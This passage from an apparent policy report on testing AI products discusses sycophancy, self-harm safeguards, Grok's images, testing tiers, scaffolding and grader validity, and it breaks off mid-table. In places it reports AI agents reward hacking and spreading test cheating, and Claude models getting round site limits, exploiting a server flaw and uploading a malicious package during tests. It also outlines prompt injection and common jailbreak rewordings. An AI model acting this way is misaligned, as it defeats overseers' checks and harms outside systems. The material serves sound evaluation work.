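The release tests mostly looked good. Users seemed to like the new version in an *A/B test*, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users, with some questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

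Some expert testers said the update felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back based on their impressions alone. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

A test for sycophancy would very likely have caught the problem, since OpenAI could see it within two days of the full release. Testing more topics might not have caught it, because OpenAI's tests left out a kind of harm, flattery, that can appear in any use.

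Missing tests are only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also overruled a warning from its testers. But the warning was vague. The testers worried mainly about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI would have found it harder to set aside a test result that measured sycophancy.

The episode counts against the claim that providers can name serious uses in advance. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The episode also gives some support to the claim that later fixes are enough. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day. But the problem was blatant, and a model with a milder one might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use for much longer.

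### Safeguards that weakened in long conversations

OpenAI already treated self-harm as a serious subject. According to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people towards help.

GPT-4o also did well on the standard tests, with a perfect score of 1.000 for self-harm in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On a newer set of tests, which uses many-message conversations that better resemble real use, it scored 0.849 where users expressed an intention to harm themselves and 0.735 where they sought instructions for doing so. The newer set was harder in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole difference. Anyone who saw only the perfect score would have badly misjudged the product.

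In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, then many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules.

Adam Raine's parents filed their lawsuit that month. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports their allegation that OpenAI's moderation software rated the self-harm risk of the last image he sent at 0%, despite months of earlier conversations about suicide. If so, checking each image without the surrounding conversation was inadequate. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI's decision to bring forward GPT-4o's release in 2024 to compete with Google "made proper safety testing impossible".

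Others have since made similar claims. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14, 2026, including eight from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of rushing out models with too little safety testing. The harms they cite range from encouraging suicide to poor tax advice, so they include some from uses that a selective tester would not rank as high-risk.

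Self-harm was already a tested use, so testing more uses would not have caught the weakness in long conversations. OpenAI probably would have caught it by testing self-harm under more conditions, since its many-message tests showed a large gap once it ran them. It is less clear whether the company ignored a known result. OpenAI writes that it learned of the weakness "over time" but gives no date, and the claims about a rushed release are the plaintiffs' allegations.

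In October 2025, OpenAI published GPT-5's scores on three kinds of difficult conversation, using more than 1,000 conversations of each kind. The scores are the share of replies that met OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI had long included one of the three kinds, suicide and self-harm, in its standard release tests, and was now adding the other two.

| Kind of conversation | Already in standard release tests | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
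|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | No | 50% | 97% |
| Other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis | No | 27% | 92% |

The previous model did best on the subject that OpenAI already tested before each release, and the update brought the other subjects up to the same level. One would expect this if companies improve what they measure. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three test sets differ and OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies. But it supports the worry of those who favor comprehensive testing that a use outside the standard tests can stay much less safe than one inside them.

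Deep testing of a known problem can also be incomplete. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that, in tests where signs of risk emerged gradually, an update had improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. If that is relative to the earlier score, the earlier score was at most 67%. OpenAI calls recognising such risks a "difficult, long-term challenge".

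### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn pictures of real people into sexualised images. An AI Forensics study of images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, according to Computer Weekly. Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026) quotes a statement in Grok's name that attributed images of minors in minimal clothing to "lapses in safeguards".

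The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation of X on January 12. Within three days, X told the regulator that new measures would prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

Testing only high-risk uses should have been enough to catch Grok generating sexual images of real people. Such images belong near the top of any list of severe harms for an image generator, and the failure was easy to reproduce. If Grok had complied with only one in five requests for them, a tester who made 20 requests would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure.

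The public record doesn't show whether xAI ran such a test and ignored the result, or never ran one. Ofcom's investigation may help answer this. It is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026).

X's quick response suggests that it could have put some safeguard in place before release. The response did little for people whose pictures others had already altered and shared, because X cannot recall every copy. For this kind of harm, testing a product before release is much better than fixing it afterward.

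### How to set the tiers

A regulator or provider that wants to test some uses more deeply than others needs a rule for deciding which. The simplest is to go by sector, as the AI Act partly does when it lists areas such as employment and education. Companies can easily tell whether they sell to hospitals or banks, and these sectors often have experienced regulators. But a sector contains trivial uses as well as dangerous ones, which is why the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks. Sector lists also miss harms that can occur in any sector, such as GPT-4o's flattery of its users.

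The FDA's discussion paper instead sorts the functions of medical devices by two measures. The first is how independently the function acts. Lenz lists four levels: providing information without directing action, directing action, taking action under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be, from limited to severe, if someone relied on an incorrect output. Risk rises with both. An app that explains what cholesterol is would rank low, and one that adjusts a patient's insulin unsupervised would rank high.

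Hall Render explains that the boundary between informing and directing is gradual. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words like "should" or "recommend". For example, "People with your reading usually take two more units" is close to an instruction. According to the FDA, telling the user to talk to a doctor may not make such an output less directive.

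The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but wants clearer criteria for placing a device on them. It also warns that sharp lines between categories would encourage manufacturers to design products around those lines rather than the actual risk. For example, a company might reword the insulin advice to qualify for a lower tier, even though patients would still follow it. The Chamber wants testing requirements to rise gradually with risk, and opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it.

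The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as a basis for discussion and proposes no change in policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not specify how much scrutiny each part of the grid would require. A company can therefore use the axes to rank two functions, but not yet to determine how many tests to run.

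Frontier testing uses a different rule, based on whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. OpenAI checks potentially frontier models for the ability to do severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. This rule suits rare disasters because it does not depend on how often customers ask for such help. It does little to catch everyday harm. An update to GPT-4o's personality would probably have raised no concern about weapons, so a company that based its tiers only on catastrophic capability would have tested it lightly.

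The table applies each rule to four things a chatbot might do, assuming a sector list that covers health and hiring. It also extends the FDA's axes beyond the medical devices they were meant for.

| What the chatbot does | By sector | By autonomy and severity | By catastrophic capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how vaccines work | Deep test | Light test | Light test |
| Tells a patient to double a heart medicine | Deep test | Deep test | Light test |
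| Agrees with a user's delusions | Light test | Unclear | Light test |
| Writes software for a major cyberattack | Light test | Unclear | Deep test |

The FDA's axes work best for the two medical examples, because they separate advice that could kill someone from general education. They fit the other two examples badly. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion ranks low for autonomy because it gives no instruction and takes no action, but the consequences may be severe. The FDA's severity axis concerns incorrect outputs, whereas the danger in the cyberattack comes from software that works. Grok's images would raise the same problem.

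A provider of a general assistant could apply several rules and test each use as deeply as the strictest one requires. That would put more uses in the top tier and cost more. It would still miss some harms that no rule covers, which is a reason to run at least a few tests on all other uses.

### A light test for every use and a deep one for a few

Suppose a provider can run 10,000 tests on a chatbot with 24 uses and considers four of them high-risk. The table shows the harm rates the provider could rule out under three plans if the tests were independent and none showed any harm.

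| Plan | In each high-risk use | In each of the other 20 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the tests equally | Above 0.7% | Above 0.7% |
| Test only the high-risk uses | Above 0.12% | None |
| Run 60 tests on each other use and spend the rest on the high-risk uses | Above 0.14% | Above 4.9% |

The light tests take 1,200 of the 10,000 tests and barely weaken the evidence about the high-risk uses. With them, the provider would probably find any common failure in the other uses and could move the affected use into the top tier before release. Dividing the tests equally would weaken the evidence much more, since the provider could then miss a harm rate about five times as high in the high-risk uses.

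This middle position fits the record better than the other two. Testing only a list of high-risk uses could have missed GPT-4o's flattery, and giving every use the same short tests would have missed the weakness in long conversations about self-harm. OpenAI moved towards the middle position in October 2025, when it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests and still had clinicians examine difficult cases.

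The light tests have to vary in more than topic. The provider could make some conversations long, write some as a teenager would, and grade every reply for flattery and dangerous advice as well as errors. One long conversation that moves from homework to loneliness tests more of what can go wrong than three separate questions about algebra.

Supporters of comprehensive testing can fairly object that a light test may give false reassurance. A use in which 2% of replies are harmful would pass all 60 tests about 30% of the time. If that use made up 1% of ChatGPT's messages, users would receive 500,000 harmful replies a day. A provider therefore shouldn't describe a use as safe because it passed a light test, and has to keep monitoring it after release.

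Those who favour testing only high-risk uses can object that even light tests need a scoring rule for each use, which is a burden on a small firm. The burden is small if the firm's product has one purpose, since there are only a few neighbouring uses to check. It is heavier if the firm sells a general assistant, but such a firm exposes its customers to the same range of harms as a large one does, though it has fewer customers. Sixty tests per use seems a reasonable minimum to ask of it, especially if AI graders do most of the scoring and people check a sample.

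The provider also has to decide before testing what it will do about a worrying result. A light test will often produce a vague warning, such as an expert's sense that the model's tone has changed, rather than a clear failure. In April 2025, OpenAI had such a warning alongside good user ratings, but no rule for which should count more. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when it cannot measure them exactly and the A/B test results look good.

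## Testing the model and testing the product built on it

A company's test results apply only to what it tested, however many tests it runs. A developer that sends test messages straight to its model learns only about the model. An online pharmacy's chatbot built on that model also includes the pharmacy's instructions, documents, filters and tools, any of which can make the product safer or more dangerous than the model on its own.

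### How the parts around a model change its behaviour

The instructions are text that the provider places before every conversation. If they tell the pharmacy's chatbot to keep customers on the site, the chatbot may be slower to advise someone with chest pain to go to hospital.

Many products also look up documents and add relevant passages to the customer's message before the model answers. A model that was accurate in tests may then repeat a wrong dose from an outdated leaflet. An attacker can also put instructions in a document, for example by posting a customer review with a line telling the chatbot to recommend one brand. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

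Filters are separate programs that check the messages going into a model or the replies coming out. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply to 5% of requests for help with misusing painkillers, and a filter catches nine in ten of those replies. The product then gives a harmful reply to 0.5% of those requests. The same filter might also block the reply to a parent who asks what to do after a child has swallowed some tablets.

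Tools let the model act, for example by placing an order, so a mistake can have consequences before anyone reads about it. Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. If a customer said in March that she was pregnant, the chatbot may still answer a year later as if she were. A test that starts with an empty memory would never show this problem.

Safe test results for the model therefore don't show that the product is safe, or vice versa. A model without access to customers' records cannot leak them, so passing a leak test is little evidence that the pharmacy's chatbot won't leak them once it can read them. If a second company builds on the same model without the filter, its customers will get harmful replies to 5% of those requests, not 0.5%.

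Singapore AISI advises evaluators to test a product's parts separately when the product fails. If a chatbot leaks a customer's address, for instance, they need to know whether it does so when using a tool or when writing its reply, because the two problems need different fixes.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use a model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by writing no emails at all. Homework is similar, because the model has no information about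 whether a teacher set the question. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, for example in the scanners that email services already run.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They agree that studying the model makes sense for harm from bad legal or medical advice. They also accept that some output, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that models should refuse to produce it.

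In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Dangerous abilities are the clearest reason to test the model itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four test runs that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models in these tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products. A product with those safeguards might refuse every request for such an attack, but the model would still have the ability, and anyone who got past the safeguards or stole the model could use it. A developer therefore has to test the model without safeguards to learn what it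 can do, and the product to learn what customers can get it to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that models added much to the danger from biological weapons, because information about pathogens was already online and the hard steps came later, in the laboratory. That doubt depends on how much a model can help with the later steps, which may change as models improve. Their advice allows for this, because they wanted red teams to watch for new abilities, such as carrying out a complex cyberattack from start to finish, instead of asking whether a model can be misused, which it always can be.

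### The same models in four arrangements

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much safety scores change when a model becomes part of a larger system. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that decides what the model sees and how often to call on it. Gringras gave 2,617 test cases to six leading models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, in four arrangements:

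- **Direct:** the model answers the question with no scaffold.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a notepad and a text search.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer for errors and bias, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the answers.

The cases came from existing benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A third set tests for sycophancy by checking whether the model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench and checks whether the model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. After exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 answers.

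Two of the three scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences are within the two percentage points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the rate to 68.6%, which is about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

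Some effects were larger than these averages. The critic made the models slightly better at recognising when a BBQ passage did not contain the answer, but when the passage did contain it, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted users' opinions 16.8 points less often, while Llama 4 resisted them 18.8 points more often. The average change on that benchmark was only 0.4 points, so a provider that relied on the average would have badly misjudged either model.

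Part of the loss under map-reduce came from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but the calls that answered the separate parts almost never included the options. Suppose a passage mentions a young man and an old man, the question is which one struggled with his phone, and the correct option is that the passage doesn't say. A model given only "Who struggled with his phone?" may well guess. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models, four of the models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, but Llama 4 regained nothing.

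The problem extends beyond multiple-choice questions, which customers seldom send. On the refusal benchmark, which has no answer options to lose, map-reduce cut the share of harmful requests that Llama 4 refused from 94.4% to 83.2%. It also had a good effect on the same benchmark, reducing the share of harmless requests that GPT-5.2 wrongly refused from 57.1% when asked directly to 37.1%.

The wording of a scaffold's instructions also affected accuracy. In another experiment, Gringras compared scaffolds that called the model the same number of times but differed in how forcefully they instructed it to look for bias. The mildest version changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points. The most forceful lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2. Under that version, the models more often responded that the answer could not be determined when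 the passage gave it. Adding a stern safety instruction may therefore make a product less accurate.

Gringras also asked five of the models 220 questions in two forms, once as multiple choice and once with an open answer.

| What the questions test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to users' opinions | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
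| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Scores on the three safety tests were about 5 to 20 points higher with open answers than with multiple choice, while scores on general knowledge were about 9 points lower. The small difference for facts about AI could easily be chance, because it is based on only ten questions. GPT-5.2 scored best at resisting users' opinions in multiple choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored best in open answers. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and an AI model graded the open ones, so some of these differences may come from the grading.

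Gringras recommends that developers report scores in both forms, test models intended for agents in at least one scaffold that splits up tasks, and check which instructions reach each part of the system. Reporting both forms takes little extra work and would make models easier to compare. A provider, however, can just test in the form its customers use. For example, Singapore AISI suggests that evaluators test a medical documentation tool on summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients, not on multiple-choice questions.

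The study's scaffolds were simple and had no web search or memory. It measured everyday faults, not dangerous abilities, and Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. The way a scaffold is built also affects scores. On 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 28 points, while one from the LangChain toolkit, which passed along the original question with every part, lowered it by only 4. So two products that both use "map-reduce" can need separate tests.

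Testing every combination of model and features soon becomes expensive. A provider that offers three models, with memory, web search and file access each optional, sells 24 versions of its product. Ruling out a 1% harm rate in every version would take more than 7,000 tests in total, all without a harmful result. It would be more practical to test two versions in depth, the one most customers use and the one with the most tools, and to test the rest lightly.

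### Agents that behave alone and cheat in a group

Some products use several AI agents that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether agents that follow a rule when working alone also follow it in a group. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it broke the rule to make the faulty test pass.

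Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then let agents open a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an earlier example to copy. In one experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

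Even without that sentence, at least one agent in a large team is likely to cheat. If each agent cheats 7% of the time, independently of the others, at least one in a team of 16 will cheat about 69% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.69). If an automatic check then accepts the cheating, most of the team may do the same.

Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that it had.

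Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of work.

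Import AI (2026) describes a similar spread in a Google DeepMind study, in which 100 agents worked together on 71 problems. After they had solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the trick spread through the agents' shared library, and they used it to pass the other 34.

Showing that agents corrupt one another is harder outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that adopted exploits other agents had suggested on a message board, but cautions that these agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

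A provider whose product uses a team of agents should test the whole team. Vaid recommends letting agents see work that a grader has already marked, because testing agents one at a time would have missed most of the cheating.

### Testing a product that can act

To test a product that can send email, spend money or delete files, a tester has to give it something to act on. For an assistant that pays a company's invoices, the tester might create a mailbox with 40 invented emails, a copy of the accounting software and a bank account with no real money in it. One email could contain a planted instruction to change a supplier's account number. The grader would then check where the money went as well as what the assistant reported.

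Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce the product's real conditions, including its filters, memory and tool outputs. It warns that tools may return garbled data or stop working. It also recommends grading the steps an agent takes, not just the result. For example, an assistant might pay the right supplier after needlessly opening staff salary records. If the product has a fixed procedure, the grader can check that it follows each step in order. A more flexible agent may find another good route, so the grader should check milestones instead.

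No copy is exact, as OpenAI found when it replayed ChatGPT conversations. An invented website with only three pages may also give the model a clue that it is in a test. Testing on real websites avoids both problems, but the product's mistakes can then affect people who never agreed to take part.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such mistakes. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed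 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

A test can also reach real systems by accident. In the incidents that The Next Web describes, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the environment online. Besides the attacks by Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code that programmers download. A model has less reason to be cautious if it treats its targets as imaginary, so testers have to check that the environment is actually offline. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved, which suggests that a company should inspect its contractors' test environments as carefully as its own.

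According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now uses a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of its recent internal evaluations and found other set-up errors that models had exploited, though none led to a breach of outside systems.

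A provider can reduce the risk by testing in stages. It can start with a closed copy of the services, then use test accounts on real services whose owners have agreed, and allow live use only after that, with a person approving each payment and deletion. The later stages would show whether the copy was realistic, while limiting the harm a mistake could cause.

### What the developer, provider and deployer can each test

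When different companies train the model, sell the product and put it to use, none of them can run all of these tests alone.

| Company | What it knows best | What it usually cannot see | What it should test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its training | Other companies' instructions, documents and tools | Dangerous abilities, and faults that could appear in any product |
| Provider | The product's instructions, filters and tools | The model's training, and each customer's local rules | The whole product, in its most common and most powerful versions |
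| Deployer | Its own documents, staff and customers | The model, and most of the product's design | Typical tasks with its own documents |

The shoe shop whose chatbot misstated its refund policy shows how the testing could be divided. The developer can measure how often its model contradicts a document it has just been given. The provider can check that the chatbot finds the right passage in a shop's policy. The shop can write 30 questions about its own refund rules and have an employee check the answers. Getting all 30 right would rule out only error rates above about 10%, but the questions would probably expose a rule that the chatbot gets wrong every time.

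Each company depends on the others for information. The shop needs a test version of the chatbot that cannot issue real refunds, the provider needs the shop's policy before launch, and both need to know the model's common faults. Companies in a Singapore pilot rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks and mostly tested with data specific to their own products, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

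Singapore AISI advises that an outside evaluator hired by a company should access the product the way customers do, with all its filters in place. In sensitive sectors, the evaluator may have to work on the company's premises. The evaluator should remove personal details from any data early, and needs experts in the field to judge whether specialised answers are right.

When companies divide the testing, each may assume that another has run a given test. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people believe in safe models partly because it would be convenient, since developers would then be liable only when a model's safety guarantees failed. Contracts could prevent some of this confusion by naming the company responsible for each test and requiring it to share the result.

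Singapore AISI notes that results for finished products are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the setting, and that evaluators still lack shared standards for reporting them. If one pharmacy chatbot has a measured harm rate of 2% and another has 3%, the first is not necessarily safer, because each provider probably used its own questions and documents. A pharmacy choosing between them would learn more by asking both chatbots the same 100 questions from its own customers.

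## Valid tests, pass marks and published standards

A shared standard could make the test results of two pharmacy chatbots comparable, but it needs more than a collection of test cases. It has to name a hazard, such as a chatbot giving a parent the wrong dose of a child's painkiller. It also needs a test that measures that hazard, a grader that reliably recognises a wrong dose, and a pass mark that the provider cannot change after seeing the results. Providers should also have to report what they tested and how often the product failed.

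Benchmarks usually supply the test cases and the scoring but leave users to set the pass mark. Most documents from standards bodies describe how to organise testing, without supplying cases or pass marks.

### Whether a test measures the harm

A test is *valid* if its results support the conclusions people draw from them. When the test measures an abstract quality such as safety, researchers call this *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how well a benchmark score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure.

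One simple way to test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests is to search its replies automatically for phrases like "I can't help with that". This detects the wording of a refusal but not whether the reply is harmful. A chatbot passes if it opens with the phrase and then gives the instructions anyway, but fails if it answers a question about a dangerous dose with the number of a poison helpline. A developer could raise the score by training the model to apologise more often, without preventing any harm.

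Even with a better grader, the requests may also be too narrow. Kaur distinguishes *behavioural safety*, which means refusing particular wordings of a request, from *structural safety*, which means avoiding the harm however someone asks. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or presenting it as role-play. Kaur therefore recommends that developers report how consistently a model behaves across rewordings, and how much better new kinds of attack work than known ones.

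Researchers can check validity by asking experts whether the cases cover every important part of the hazard. A test of children's doses that asked only about paracetamol would fail this check. Researchers can also compare test scores with later results in real use, as OpenAI did with its replayed conversations. Two other checks are *convergent validity*, which means that scores on different tests of the same quality rise and fall together, and *discriminant validity*, which means that the scores do not simply track something else, such as general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

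Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found weaknesses in almost all of them. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

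The review gives the example of mathematics benchmarks that reuse questions from an exam students sit without calculators, so the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these benchmarks would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Safety tests could mislead in the same way if experts write every question in clear, complete sentences but frightened parents do not write that way.

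Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the category that includes harmlessness, so the review is mostly indirect evidence about safety tests. Experts also disagree about validity. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A law that required only "valid" tests would therefore leave a lot of room for dispute about which tests qualify.

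### How to check a grader

A grader is *reliable* if it gives the same verdict on the same reply every time, even if that verdict is wrong. NIST warns that narrowing a concept to make scoring more reliable can make the test less valid. The program that searches for "I can't help with that" is perfectly reliable. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed with one another, but they judged something much closer to what matters, whether a reply to a distressed person was acceptable.

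In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by whether they exactly matched the correct one. Only 17% used an AI model as a grader, and 13% used human ratings. Exact matching works for multiple-choice questions, but not for advice to a parent whose child has a fever, because many different answers would be safe.

Small grading errors matter most when harm is rare. If 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, an AI grader that catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 9 harmful replies and about 100 harmless ones. The measured harm rate will be about 1.1%, or about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

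People can read the 109 flagged replies and discard the false alarms. The harmful reply that the grader missed is harder to find because it is among almost 9,900 that passed. An easier check is to give the grader 200 replies that experts already know are harmful and count how many it misses.

A standard should require separate figures for misses and false alarms, because a useless grader can still have a high overall rate of agreement with experts. In this example, a grader that passed every reply would agree with the experts 99.9% of the time but catch none of the bad replies.

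Providers also need to use the same scoring rule for customers to compare their results. Kaur points out that a stricter grader that flags borderline replies will produce a higher harm rate for the same model.

### Harmful answers and harmful outcomes

A valid test with a good grader usually measures only what the product writes. A chatbot may correctly give a child's dose in milligrams, but the parent may then pour that number of millilitres. Someone else may get a wrong answer but not act on it because a pharmacist corrects it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that testers examine immediate outputs and later consequences, such as changes in how users behave.

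Biology is a good example of how far the two can differ. AI models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has raised fears that the models could help novices make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models helped novices in a real laboratory.

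The study's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

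Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

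When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore does not rule out that the models helped, and so few people finished the core tasks that it could have missed a real effect. Still, high scores on written tests did not lead to a large advantage in the laboratory, partly because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

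The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much newer ones would help. It ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, which is too slow for a company that releases a model every few months. Outcome trials are more practical as an occasional check on cheaper tests. A provider could watch 100 parents measure coloured water after asking its chatbot about a dose. If many of them poured the wrong amount after an answer the grader had passed, the provider would need to change the scoring rule.

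### From the cost of a mistake to a pass mark

A provider can release an unsafe product or needlessly delay an acceptable one. Kaur derives a pass mark from how much worse the unsafe release would be than the needless delay.

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator should allow release only if the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the product is acceptable. If the odds are even before testing, the test results have to improve them by a factor of 100.

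The number of tests that takes depends on which harm rates count as acceptable and unacceptable. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one, for example 0.5% if the unacceptable rate is 1%. An acceptable product then passes each test with probability 0.995, and an unacceptable one with probability 0.99. Each pass multiplies the odds that the product is acceptable by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, so it takes 915 passes in a row to multiply them by 100.

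The table gives the number of clean tests for other costs and rates, starting from even odds.

| Cost of an unsafe release, compared with a needless delay | Unacceptable rate of 1% | Unacceptable rate of 0.1% | Unacceptable rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
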